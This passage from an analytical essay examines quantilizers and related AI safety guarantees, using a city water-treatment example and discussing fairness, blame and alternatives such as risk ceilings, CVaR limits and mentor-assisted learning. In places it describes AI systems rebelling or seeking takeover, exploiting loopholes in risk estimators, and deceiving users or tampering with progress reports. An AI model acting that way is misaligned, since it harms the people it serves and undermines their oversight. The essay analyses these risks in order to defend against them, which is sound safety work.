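Suppose the water supply engineers argue that p is one in a billion, which would be low enough for q = 0.01 under the British limit. If their argument is flawed, they return to the original figure of one in a million. The table shows how confident they must be in the argument.

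| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall p | Smallest q under the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in 1 billion | About 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | About 11 in 1 billion | About 0.055 |
| 1 in 10 | About 101 in 1 billion | About 0.5 |

Even in this favorable case, the engineers must be 99.9% sure of their reasoning to justify q = 0.01. If a flaw meant that p could be as high as 1 in 1,000, they could allow only about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Few people could justify that much confidence in a long argument about a complicated machine. A second, different argument for the same conclusion would help, provided the two shared no assumptions.

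People can justifiably be very confident that a disaster is unlikely if it would require many well-understood things to go wrong, and even if their argument is flawed, the chance of disaster may be tiny. But the designers have to give some reason to think the chance is so small, and a quantilizer's designers usually have less to offer than most engineers because they rely on trust in the operators instead of an account of what could go wrong.

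One likely flaw is in the base distribution. Nobody has a list of everything the operators might do, with a probability for each action, so the designers would train a model to imitate the operators, and the quantilizer would draw from that model. Michael Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) how this can fail for systems that pursue a reward while staying close to a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. A good predictor should be unsure in a situation unlike any it has seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. A capable system can bring about such a situation and then behave badly without departing far from the predictor.

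Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised predictor and a limit on average divergence, which is weaker than the quantilizer's cap on each action. But the cap is set relative to the predictor's probabilities, which may be much too high for the actions that matter.

The size of this problem is easy to calculate. Let ε be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of actions and the probability that the operators give to it. The model's chance of contaminating the water can then be as high as p + ε, and the quantilizer's can be as high as

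(p + ε)/q.

Suppose the model is accurate to within 1 in 10,000, which would be remarkable. With q = 0.01, the chance of contamination could still be as high as about 1% per decision, and over 1,000 decisions contamination could be almost certain. To meet the British limit with that q, p + ε would have to be no more than 2 in a billion. The operators' history can't establish this, however long it is, because once the quantilizer is running, the city's safety depends on what the model would do rather than what the operators did.

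## Does it matter that the system chooses the dangerous action at random?

Suppose the designers do find a trustworthy value of p, and the chance of contamination is 1 in 10,000 per decision. A resident might still object to where that chance comes from. An operator's sensible plan can turn out badly because a sound-looking pipe bursts. A quantilizer at its ceiling, however, draws at random from a set of plans that includes some that will poison the city if anyone carries them out. Once it has drawn one of those, even before it sends the plan to the pumps, the chance of disaster is no longer 1 in 10,000.

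### Two guns and some coins

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes cases that illustrate the difference. Someone aims a gun with 100 chambers at a woman, Amber, and there is a 1% chance that many other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. If only one chamber holds a bullet, pulling the trigger has a 1% chance of killing Amber, and Barrington thinks that enough lives at stake could justify it. If 99 chambers hold bullets, pulling the trigger will almost certainly kill her. In that case, a moral absolutist, who believes that no amount of good can justify violating a duty such as the duty not to kill, will say he must not pull it.

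Now suppose he tosses some coins and pulls the trigger of the second gun only if they all land heads. With seven coins, the chance that he kills Amber is about 0.8%, which is lower than with the first gun. Yet tossing the coins seems much worse, because if they all land heads, he will do something he knows is almost certain to kill her. Barrington says tossing the coins violates a principle called Forbidden Randomization: "Randomizing over forbidden acts is forbidden." If one act is forbidden and another is allowed, he should simply do the allowed one.

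Absolutists find it hard to obey this principle. They have to permit small risks of killing, or they could hardly do anything, and a random device can turn a large risk into a small one. Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, first rules out acts with too high an expected amount of wrongdoing and then picks the best of the rest. In one example, where the limit is a 5% chance of killing one person, tossing five coins reduces the 99% risk to about 3%, so the theory doesn't rule out the coin-tosser's act. Barrington finds this result hard to defend, but doubts that any version of absolutism can avoid it.

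A regulator's limit on the chance of catastrophe has the same weakness. A system can meet the limit no matter how lethal one of its options is, as long as it is unlikely enough to draw that option.

But the quantilizer's designers, unlike the coin-tosser who knows what the gun will do, do not know which plans are fatal. If Forbidden Randomization covers every act that is in fact disastrous, it rules out even a machine that imitates the human operators, since that machine might draw the same fatal plans. If it covers only acts that someone has recognised as forbidden, designers can comply by remaining ignorant. A sensible version would have to depend on what the designers could reasonably have found out.

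### What the draw protects against

The designers could avoid a lottery by always using the same plan. Suppose the top 1% consists of 10,000 equally likely plans, exactly one of which is fatal, and the designers always use the lowest-ranked one. If they have no idea where the fatal plan ranks, they might estimate the chance that they have picked it as 1 in 10,000, the same as for a random draw.

That figure depends on the fatal plan being no more likely to be in that position than in any other, and the designers have no evidence for this. With a random draw, the chance is 1 in 10,000 wherever the fatal plan ranks. Always using one plan also gives up the protection of the bound. If a thousand cities all settled on the fatal plan, every one would poison its water. With independent draws, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them would do so on a given night.

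So the draw is for the residents' benefit, unlike the coins, which only make a forbidden act less likely. This seems to me the best answer to the complaint that the city is gambling with people's lives. It is less persuasive for a system that makes many similar decisions, because a city that has used one plan for a year has good evidence that the plan is safe in ordinary conditions, while a quantilizer keeps drawing plans that nobody has tried.

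### Does a fair lottery settle the matter?

A defender of the quantilizer might say that the city has to justify only its policy of drawing, not each plan the system draws. Fair lotteries seem to work like this. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, a doctor may toss a coin, and the loser has no complaint when the winner gets it. *Assessing risky social situations* mentions the objection that theories that value equal chances may imply it is always better to toss again before handing over the prize, since that would make the chances equal again. One reply it cites is that a decision may depend on the past. Both patients have already had an equal chance, so there is no need to toss again.

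People do not always stand by a lottery's result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option that gave people fair chances beforehand, then switch to the one with the fairer outcome once the result was known. Participants who switched may have had preferences that were inconsistent over time, or they may have been following rules of fairness, which can require different things before and after a draw.

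Even if people must accept the result of a fair lottery, the kidney case differs from the water supply because one of the patients has to go without a kidney. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail a different thousand children whom nobody can identify. The doctors choose one at random and then learn the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks they should not switch, because switching would just be an unnecessary second lottery that another thousand children would lose. But the other 9,999 plans in the quantilizer's top 1% would poison nobody. If the quantilizer drew the fatal plan, the city could reject it and save 10,000 people without anyone else dying in their place.

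Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories that justify harming people by appeal to their prospects. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) criticises ex ante deontology, which combines rules against harming people with the idea that one should act in everyone's interest where possible. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case of this kind, in which three people are trapped in suitcases and a train is about to hit two of them. Pushing the third suitcase would save those two but kill the person inside. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. Waiting an hour to push would spare all three some extra trauma, but by then everyone would be able to see who would die, so pushing would no longer be in everyone's interest.

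Someone who foresees that they will refuse to push later has to push now, although pushing later would be better for everyone. The alternative is to wait and then push anyway, because that was the best plan at the start. The essay's objection is that what is right today could then depend on what somebody knew decades ago. Kowalczyk thinks such cases force us to choose between commonsense rules against harming and a more consequentialist morality, and favours the second.

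A city that justified its quantilizer only by the residents' prospects before the draw would have similar options. It could connect the system directly to the pumps, so that nobody saw a plan in time to object, or it could see that a plan was fatal and carry it out anyway because the policy had been a good one. Both options are absurd, and consequentialists would agree, because poisoning the city, unlike pushing the suitcase, saves nobody.

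Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against judging options only by each person's prospects. Their title suggests that people should choose an option now if they can tell that they would prefer it whatever the missing facts turned out to be. The designers cannot use this test to pick a plan, because with full information they would choose a safe one, and they do not know which plans are safe. The test is more helpful in the earlier example where all the risk fell on the one district with old pipes. If the city would reject that arrangement whichever of the 100 districts had the old pipes, it should do so before anyone reads the records.

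### Looking before acting

If anyone can recognise that the plan the system has drawn is fatal, carrying it out is indefensible. The 1 in 10,000 figure was the chance of drawing such a plan, and it doesn't justify carrying the plan out. Looking at the plan would not help if nobody could recognise the danger, and the guarantee is meant for dangers of that kind.

Many dangers probably lie between these extremes. A chemist listing every dangerous plan in advance might never think of mixing water from two particular sources, but might see the problem at once in a plan that did so. Checking plans after the draw also takes far less time than checking the whole base distribution. The system draws 1,000 plans a year, which an engineer could check in about 17 hours at a minute each. Frick's appeal to reasonable limits on what people must do to find out could hardly excuse designers for not looking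 at the one plan they were about to use.

The designers also have to decide what happens when a plan fails the check. The simplest answer is to draw again until one passes, but this weakens the guarantee. If the check rejects a share r of all draws, each plan that passes becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so the amplification factor can rise from 1/q to

1/(q × (1 − r)).

With q = 0.01 and a check that rejects half of all draws, the factor is 200. If the check catches 90% of fatal draws, the highest chance of contamination falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If it catches none of them, that chance rises to 1 in 5,000. Drawing again therefore makes the system safer only if the check rejects a larger share of fatal draws than of all draws. A check that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar might not do this, since a plan that slightly under-treats the water looks much like an ordinary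 one.

The designers can avoid most of this problem by replacing a rejected plan with a single draw from the base distribution. The factor for any plan is then at most 1/q + r, or 100.5 in this example. The city loses some performance whenever the check rejects a plan, but a poor check can do very little harm. The system could also pause and ask a human, which raises the separate question of what the human would know.

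### Discarding the top of the ranking

Another proposal is to discard the very best-scoring actions before drawing one at random. If an action scores implausibly well, its score may reflect a mistake in the utility function. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions people who care about their health but measure their steps. Very high step counts usually mean a lot of walking, but the highest count ever recorded may well come from a broken counter.

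AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that discarding the top is "likely a good idea" but that nobody can prove it helps without many extra assumptions about the utility function or the actions. The original guarantee can still hold, though, if the designers keep the selection the same size. Discarding the top 0.1% and drawing from the remaining 0.9% would raise the amplification factor from 100 to about 111. Adding the next 0.1% below the old cut would bring the selection back to 1% of the base distribution and the factor back to 100.

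The table shows the effect when one fatal plan has a base probability of one in a million.

| Where the fatal plan ranks | Chance of drawing it from the top 1% | Chance after discarding the top 0.1% and adding the next 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Between the top 0.1% and the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between the top 1% and the top 1.1% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
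| Lower | 0 | 0 |

Discarding the top-ranked slice of plans makes the system safer only if that slice contains more of the danger than the slice that replaces it. That seems likely if the most dangerous plans are extreme exploits of a gap in the utility function. It is less likely if the danger comes from moderate under-treatment, which saves some money but not enough to rank at the very top. The worst case doesn't improve, because all of the danger might lie in the plans that the designers keep.

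The change also gives the city worse performance, because lower-scoring plans replace the best ones. The loss may be small for a water system, but it might defeat the purpose of building a system for a task where only a few exceptional actions would succeed.

### Who is to blame after a catastrophic draw?

Suppose two cities install the same quantilizer on the same evidence, and one city's system randomly selects a fatal plan. People will blame that city far more, although the cities differed only in which plan was selected. Philosophers call this moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, a driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself much more if a child happens to run into the road than if none does.

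The draw gives the unlucky city new duties. It must stop the system, tell the public what happened and support the victims' families. But both cities decided to install the system for the same reasons, so the draw doesn't change how reckless that decision was, and if the unlucky city was wrong to impose the risk, so was the lucky one.

The theorem limits only an average, so no series of disasters can contradict it. The designers could truthfully say that the bound held even if the system had poisoned the water every night for a month. But a disaster can cast doubt on p. The resident thought there was a 1% chance that p was one in a thousand instead of one in a million. If the chance of contamination is as high as the bound allows under either figure, and the system's first decision contaminates the water, she should now think there is about a 91% chance that the higher figure was right. The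 designers would then have to explain why they had trusted the lower one.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that blame attaches to the cause of a hazard rather than to the hazard itself or its probability. The bound concerns only probability. Whether the designers are to blame also depends on how the danger arose, which was partly because they built a system that favours cheap treatment and let it choose among plans nobody had examined. The random draw does not relieve them of responsibility. The man with the gun could not blame the coins, because he had decided what would happen if they all landed heads. The designers are less culpable than he is, since they did not know which plan was lethal, but they did know that their system might draw a lethal one.

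A random choice by a machine can still leave it unclear which person should answer for the harm. Thoma discusses the worry about "responsibility gaps", where a machine causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. One way to close such a gap is to hold users responsible, as German law does for damage caused by parking-distance systems. But Thoma suggests that if designers try to reflect users' values without giving users any control, most of the responsibility may lie with the designers.

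By that reasoning, a night-shift operator who cannot see or stop the random draw is hardly to blame for the result. If she has to approve every plan, she is partly responsible. But even at the highest risk the quantilizer allows, only 1 plan in 10,000 would contaminate the water, and she may stop reading closely after approving thousands of harmless ones. Requiring a check she cannot realistically perform would shield the designers from blame without making the residents any safer.

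Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose sharing responsibility among everyone who takes the same risk. They suggest that all users of self-driving cars pay for the harm through a tax or compulsory insurance, because the owner of a car that kills someone may have done nothing that other owners did not do. If 1,000 towns ran copies of the water system and one copy poisoned 10,000 people, each town's share of the earlier $100 billion bill would be $100 million.

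Sharing the cost of bad luck this way is fair only if the towns took the same risk. A town that had stopped checking its plans to save 17 hours a year would have taken a greater risk, and the other 999 towns could reasonably refuse to share the cost.

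## What other guarantees could answer the objections?

A town that objects to sharing the cost of a poisoning could ask its supplier for a stronger guarantee. A quantilizer's designers guarantee only that its expected harm will be at most 1/q times the expected harm the operators would cause. They could offer a guarantee that answers the residents' objections more directly, but they would usually need to know more to do so.

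| Promise | What the designers must know | Objection it meets |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe stays below a fixed figure | Which outcomes are catastrophic, and how likely each action is to cause them | A multiple gives no idea how large the risk is |
| The average of the worst outcomes stays below a fixed figure | How bad the worst outcomes are, and how likely | An ordinary average can hide a rare disaster |
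| No person's risk exceeds a fixed figure | Whom each action would harm | A few people may bear all the risk |
| The system does nothing that people can't repair | Which harms are reparable | Nobody can compensate the dead |
| A human decides when the system can't bound the risk | When a situation is unfamiliar | Nobody examined the plan |

### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A limit on average cost can lead a system to choose an option with a higher risk of disaster. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that can reach its goal by two paths. The first path costs less on average but is more likely to cost over 10. If a cost over 10 means a catastrophe, a system that compares only average costs will choose the more dangerous path. The paper's algorithm instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold.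 But it learns by trial and error and meets the limit only after training, so a waterworks could not train it on live pipes.

Existing records are a safer source. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy, such as imitating the operators, and a better-performing policy that nobody has tested. They combine the two by capping each action's probability under the untested policy at a fixed multiple of its probability under the safe one, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. To choose the cap, they reweight the safe policy's records, so that if the new policy would take an action three times as often, any harm that followed it counts three times. They start with the tightest cap and loosen it until the estimated risk would exceed the user's declared limit. The estimate also allows for the worst possible outcome of the next decision.

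A quantilizer's designers could choose q in a similar way. That allowance alone would require roughly 500 million recorded decisions without a contamination to keep q = 0.01 within the British limit of 1 in 5,000 per year. The rule of three required 1.5 billion, but it gave 95% confidence. The guarantee that Prinster and colleagues prove holds only on average over the records that designers might have collected, so a city with a misleadingly clean record could still choose too small a q. The safe policy must also already meet the limit, and the human operators in the water example do not meet it.

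The limits in their experiments were much looser than those a regulator would set. In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method controlled that rate, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

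Designers could also check the risk of each action just before the system takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that weights theories of the world by how well they fit the evidence, keeps the plausible ones, and rejects an action if any of these predicts too high a chance of harm. If the true theory was among the candidates and the cut-off for plausibility is low enough, the guardrail will very probably keep that theory, and the true chance of harm from any action it allows will then be below the limit.

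Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded and killed the agent if a reward was too high. The agent often died when the guardrail kept few theories, and it earned little when the guardrail kept many, because almost every action was then rejected. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed frequent deaths if it accepted a 10% risk at each step, since 25 steps at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator.

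Some recent guarantees are relative, like the quantilizer's. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) groups possible predictors by how well they perform in training. It bounds the probability of ending up with a harmful predictor by a constant times the largest initial share of harmful predictors in any group. Anyone relying on this bound needs a figure for that share, just as the city needs one for p.

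### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If a system's CVaR at the 5% level is 20 deaths, the worst 5% of its decisions cause 20 deaths each, on average. Value at risk is the cost at which that worst 5% begins. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums needs CVaR, while the maker of a self-driving car needs value at risk, because limiting it is equivalent to limiting the probability of an accident. A limit on CVaR is stricter than the same limit on value at risk, since the average of the worst outcomes is at least as high as the cost where they begin.

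A quantilizer already gives a guarantee of this kind. Within the worst fraction α of its draws, an action's share is at most Q(a)/α. Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, that share is at most γ(a)/(αq). The costliest way to distribute probability under this cap is to put all of it on the worst fraction αq of the base distribution. Therefore

CVaR of the quantilizer at level α ≤ CVaR of the base distribution at level αq.

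With α = 5% and q = 0.01, the average over the worst 5% of the quantilizer's decisions is at most the average over the worst 0.05% of the operators' decisions. In the water supply example, contamination makes up 1 in 500 of that worst 0.05%, so the quantilizer's average is at most 20 deaths.

This measure partly answers the complaint that expected cost treats very different risks alike. When expected cost is at the ceiling, the certain death of one worker has a CVaR of 1 at the 5% level, while contamination has a CVaR of 20. But the one-in-10-billion chance of extinction also has a CVaR of 20, because the CVaR of a single kind of disaster rarer than α is its expected cost divided by α. The two disasters get different values only if α is below 1 in 10,000. If α is one in a million, for example, contamination has a CVaR of 10,000 and extinction has a CVaR of a million.

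To turn this into an absolute limit, the city would have to estimate how harmful the worst 0.05% of the operators' decisions are. A century of records at 1,000 decisions a year would contain only 50 such decisions, probably with no contamination among them, so the estimate would be far too low.

A cautious method can at least show when the records contain too little data. *Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2020) describes a method that aims to reduce the worst costs and to give each decision a limit that its cost will exceed with no more than a chosen probability. In a simulation, untreated patients had slightly better blood pressure on average, but it varied far more. A policy that considered only averages treated nobody, while the paper's policy treated many patients to avoid the worst results. The data contained no treated cases among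 younger men, so the method set their limit for treatment at the highest possible cost. Applied to water, it would give no reassurance about treatments that the operators had never tried.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies similar limits to language models, keeping only prompts whose CVaR, or another chosen measure, is very probably below a limit. Designers still have to choose the measure, and their choice can change which option ranks best. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks possible paths for a self-driving car by expected cost, worst case, value at risk and CVaR, and finds that no path is best under every measure and threshold.

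### A limit for each person

Residents with old pipes object more to their own one-in-a-million chance of death than to the city's total risk. The designers could choose the probability of each action to get the best performance while keeping every resident's chance of death below, say, 1 in 10 million. If they know whom each action would harm, they can solve this as a linear program. The system could then under-treat the water in the district with old pipes at most a tenth as often as before.

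The cap might cost the city more than the expected harm it prevents. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* defends safety standards stricter than a comparison of costs and benefits would require. Keating argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits because of the value of autonomy. If so, cheaper water for the other 99 districts may not be reason enough to lift the cap.

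Self-driving cars face the same issue whenever they choose how much room to give a cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that their decisions must consider the risk from each road user's perspective. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already built a planner that calculates a separate risk for every road user. It works in four steps:

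1. Generate many possible paths. For each path and each road user, multiply the probability of a collision by the harm it would do.
2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. Score the paths in the highest level available.
4. Follow the best one for a single time step, then plan again.

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives the probability of a collision. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, depending on the speeds and masses involved and the angle and place of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm estimate to American crash records and deliberately left out age and gender.

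The score includes comfort and travel time as well as risk if a valid path exists, and only risk otherwise. The risk score combines the average risk to all road users, the average difference in risk between them, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. It also gives less weight to risks to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. These four principles and the maximum acceptable risk make five in total.

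Suppose one path gives three people risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, and another gives each of them 0.035. The first path has the lower average risk, 0.03, but the average difference between people is about 0.033 on that path and zero on the second. If only these two principles counted, and counted equally, the first path would score 0.063 and the second 0.035, so the car would choose the second despite its higher total risk.

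The test used 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways in regions including the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one that minimized the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. They still faced more risk than the car, because collisions hurt them more. The harm in simulated accidents broadly matched these results, although harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

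The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the test left out the principle of responsibility. It weighted the other principles equally, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to decide the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk. In a follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), lower maximums reduced risk across 2,000 scenarios. TUM, the Munich university where the team developed the planner, announced plans to road-test it in a research vehicle.

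This is good evidence that engineers can build fairness between people into a machine's choices, at least where they know the possible harm and can predict it from moment to moment. But the car will exceed the planner's maximum if every path does, because a moving car has to take some path.

### Harms that people can repair

A designer who can't estimate probabilities could restrict what the system can damage. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle strict enough to prevent large catastrophes without halting progress. The paper's Reparability Principle has two versions. The first forbids imposing a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. The second forbids imposing a risk of reparable harm if the damage would exceed what people could realistically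 repair.

Human extinction is a clear case for the first version, which would rule out a quantilizer that might cause it, whatever the value of q. Contamination is harder to classify, because 10,000 deaths don't destroy a kind of thing, but nobody can undo them either. Counting every death as irreparable would make the principle forbid driving and bring back the problem of paralysis, while counting none would leave out most of what the residents fear. The second version fits damage to the waterworks better, since a city can flush its pipes but may be unable to clean a poisoned aquifer.

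The principle is most useful for designing equipment. The city could hold treated water in a tank for a day and test it before releasing it. Many dosing errors would then waste a tank of water instead of killing people. The designers wouldn't need to know how likely each error was, but they would need to be sure that the tests could detect it.

### Handing the decision to a human

Unlike a moving car, the water system can stop and ask an operator. Asking what the operator would do is more useful than asking whether a plan is safe, which requires the operator to recognise the danger. Any operator can say what they would do, and following that answer carries only the operators' usual risk.

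Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a human mentor for help. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, and they want it to be nearly as high as the mentor's. They prove that in general this is impossible without constant supervision. In the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

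The result is much better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. In that case, as the number of steps grows, the difference between the learner's total chance of catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero, as does the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents whose actions change the situations they face later.

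The learner never has to observe or describe harm. It relies on the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The guarantee holds for every pattern of danger that satisfies this assumption, much as the quantilizer's holds for every non-negative cost function. For the water system, the assumption would fail if two nights looked alike to the machine but the purity alarm was off on one of them. The method also guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor, so a city that wanted cheaper water than its operators could supply would need a different approach.

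Some designs give human control priority over every other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate goals, with deference to humans and access to the off switch first and the task last. It proves a bound on the probability of any safety violation, even when the agent has learned the goals imperfectly. Such an agent would stop when told to, but the operator would still need a reason to give the order.

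### Making the AI itself cautious

All these designs limit a system's actions. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes changing its preferences, to protect against an AI that would deliberately rebel. AI companies would train their systems to value each additional dollar less than the last, then pay the systems for their work. Even if such a system had other goals, it would prefer a likely small income to a less likely takeover of the world.

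With w as the AI's wealth in dollars, one suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, however much it owns. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. An offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time, is then enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

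The proposal fails if an AI is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that people would pay it. An AI that learned caution from small gambles may also not be cautious when it has a chance of taking over the world, though Forethought reports early experiments in which much of the caution carried over. Another objection is that such AIs would rebel only once they were sure to succeed, so people wouldn't get the warning that a failed attempt would give. Forethought replies that people could get a warning without the damage by paying a misaligned AI to reveal itself.

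A cautious AI might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of what it regards as a catastrophe. Forethought estimates that the AI would accept a doubling of that risk if it were more than 50% sure of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, and a tenfold increase if it were more than 90% sure. By the same pattern, it would need to be 99% sure to accept a hundredfold increase, the most that a 0.01-quantilizer can cause.

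Caution about money would not protect the city from an honest mistake, because an AI would see no gamble in a plan it wrongly believed was safe. The quantilizer's bound covers mistakes, but Forethought points out that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. By contrast, Forethought argues that the kind of risk aversion it proposes would survive an AI's own reflection, because it is consistent with maximizing expected utility.

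### When nobody can describe the harm

A defender of quantilizers can reply that most of these guarantees assume that the original problem is already solved. If the designers could say which outcomes were catastrophic and how likely each action was to cause them, they could write that into the utility function. A ceiling, a CVaR limit and a cap for each person all need a list of harms and don't limit any harm missing from it, whereas a quantilizer limits the expected cost even of harms that nobody has listed.

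The reply is strong against those three but weaker against asking for help, which doesn't require a description of harm either. Designers should still use what they do know about harm, such as which poisons to test for.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed using quantilization against a harm that is especially hard to describe. In this proposal, an AI helps a user with a long task and judges its progress by the user's estimate of success. The AI could raise that estimate by deceiving the user or tampering with the report, which Kosoy calls corruption. The proposal counts corruption as failure, so if the user correctly believes that working alone carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure in the next day, the chance of corruption from the user's own actions is at most 1 in 1,000. An AI that quantilizes the user's behaviour for that day with q = 0.1 then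 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting the report. After that day, the AI checks the new estimate and can begin another short stretch.

This gives the designers a figure for p without requiring them to list every form of deception. But the figure is only as accurate as the user's forecast, and the risk adds up over many stretches. People may be able to judge a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on a familiar task, but they can hardly judge a chance of one in a billion.

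The designers of a quantilizer for a waterworks could keep its cap on expected cost to guard against unknown harms and add other safeguards against known ones. Suppose engineers can recognise and forbid the plans that account for nine-tenths of the contamination risk, whether an operator or the machine proposes them. They replace those plans with the next-best ones, which keeps the amplification factor at 100. The system also leaves 900 of its 1,000 yearly decisions to the operators because the situations are unfamiliar. Tests on a holding tank catch nine out of ten of the remaining contaminations.

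| Safeguards | Highest chance of contamination in a year |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 9.5% |
| And forbidding recognised dangers | 1% |
| And leaving 900 decisions to the operators | 0.11% |
| And testing water in a holding tank | 0.011% |

The last figure is about 1 in 9,000, which meets the British limit of 1 in 5,000. To achieve this, the city gives up the machine's savings on nine decisions out of ten. The calculation also assumes that the tests can detect dangers the engineers missed. If the tests miss the same poison the engineers did, the tank doesn't reduce the chance, which stays at 0.11%, more than five times the limit.
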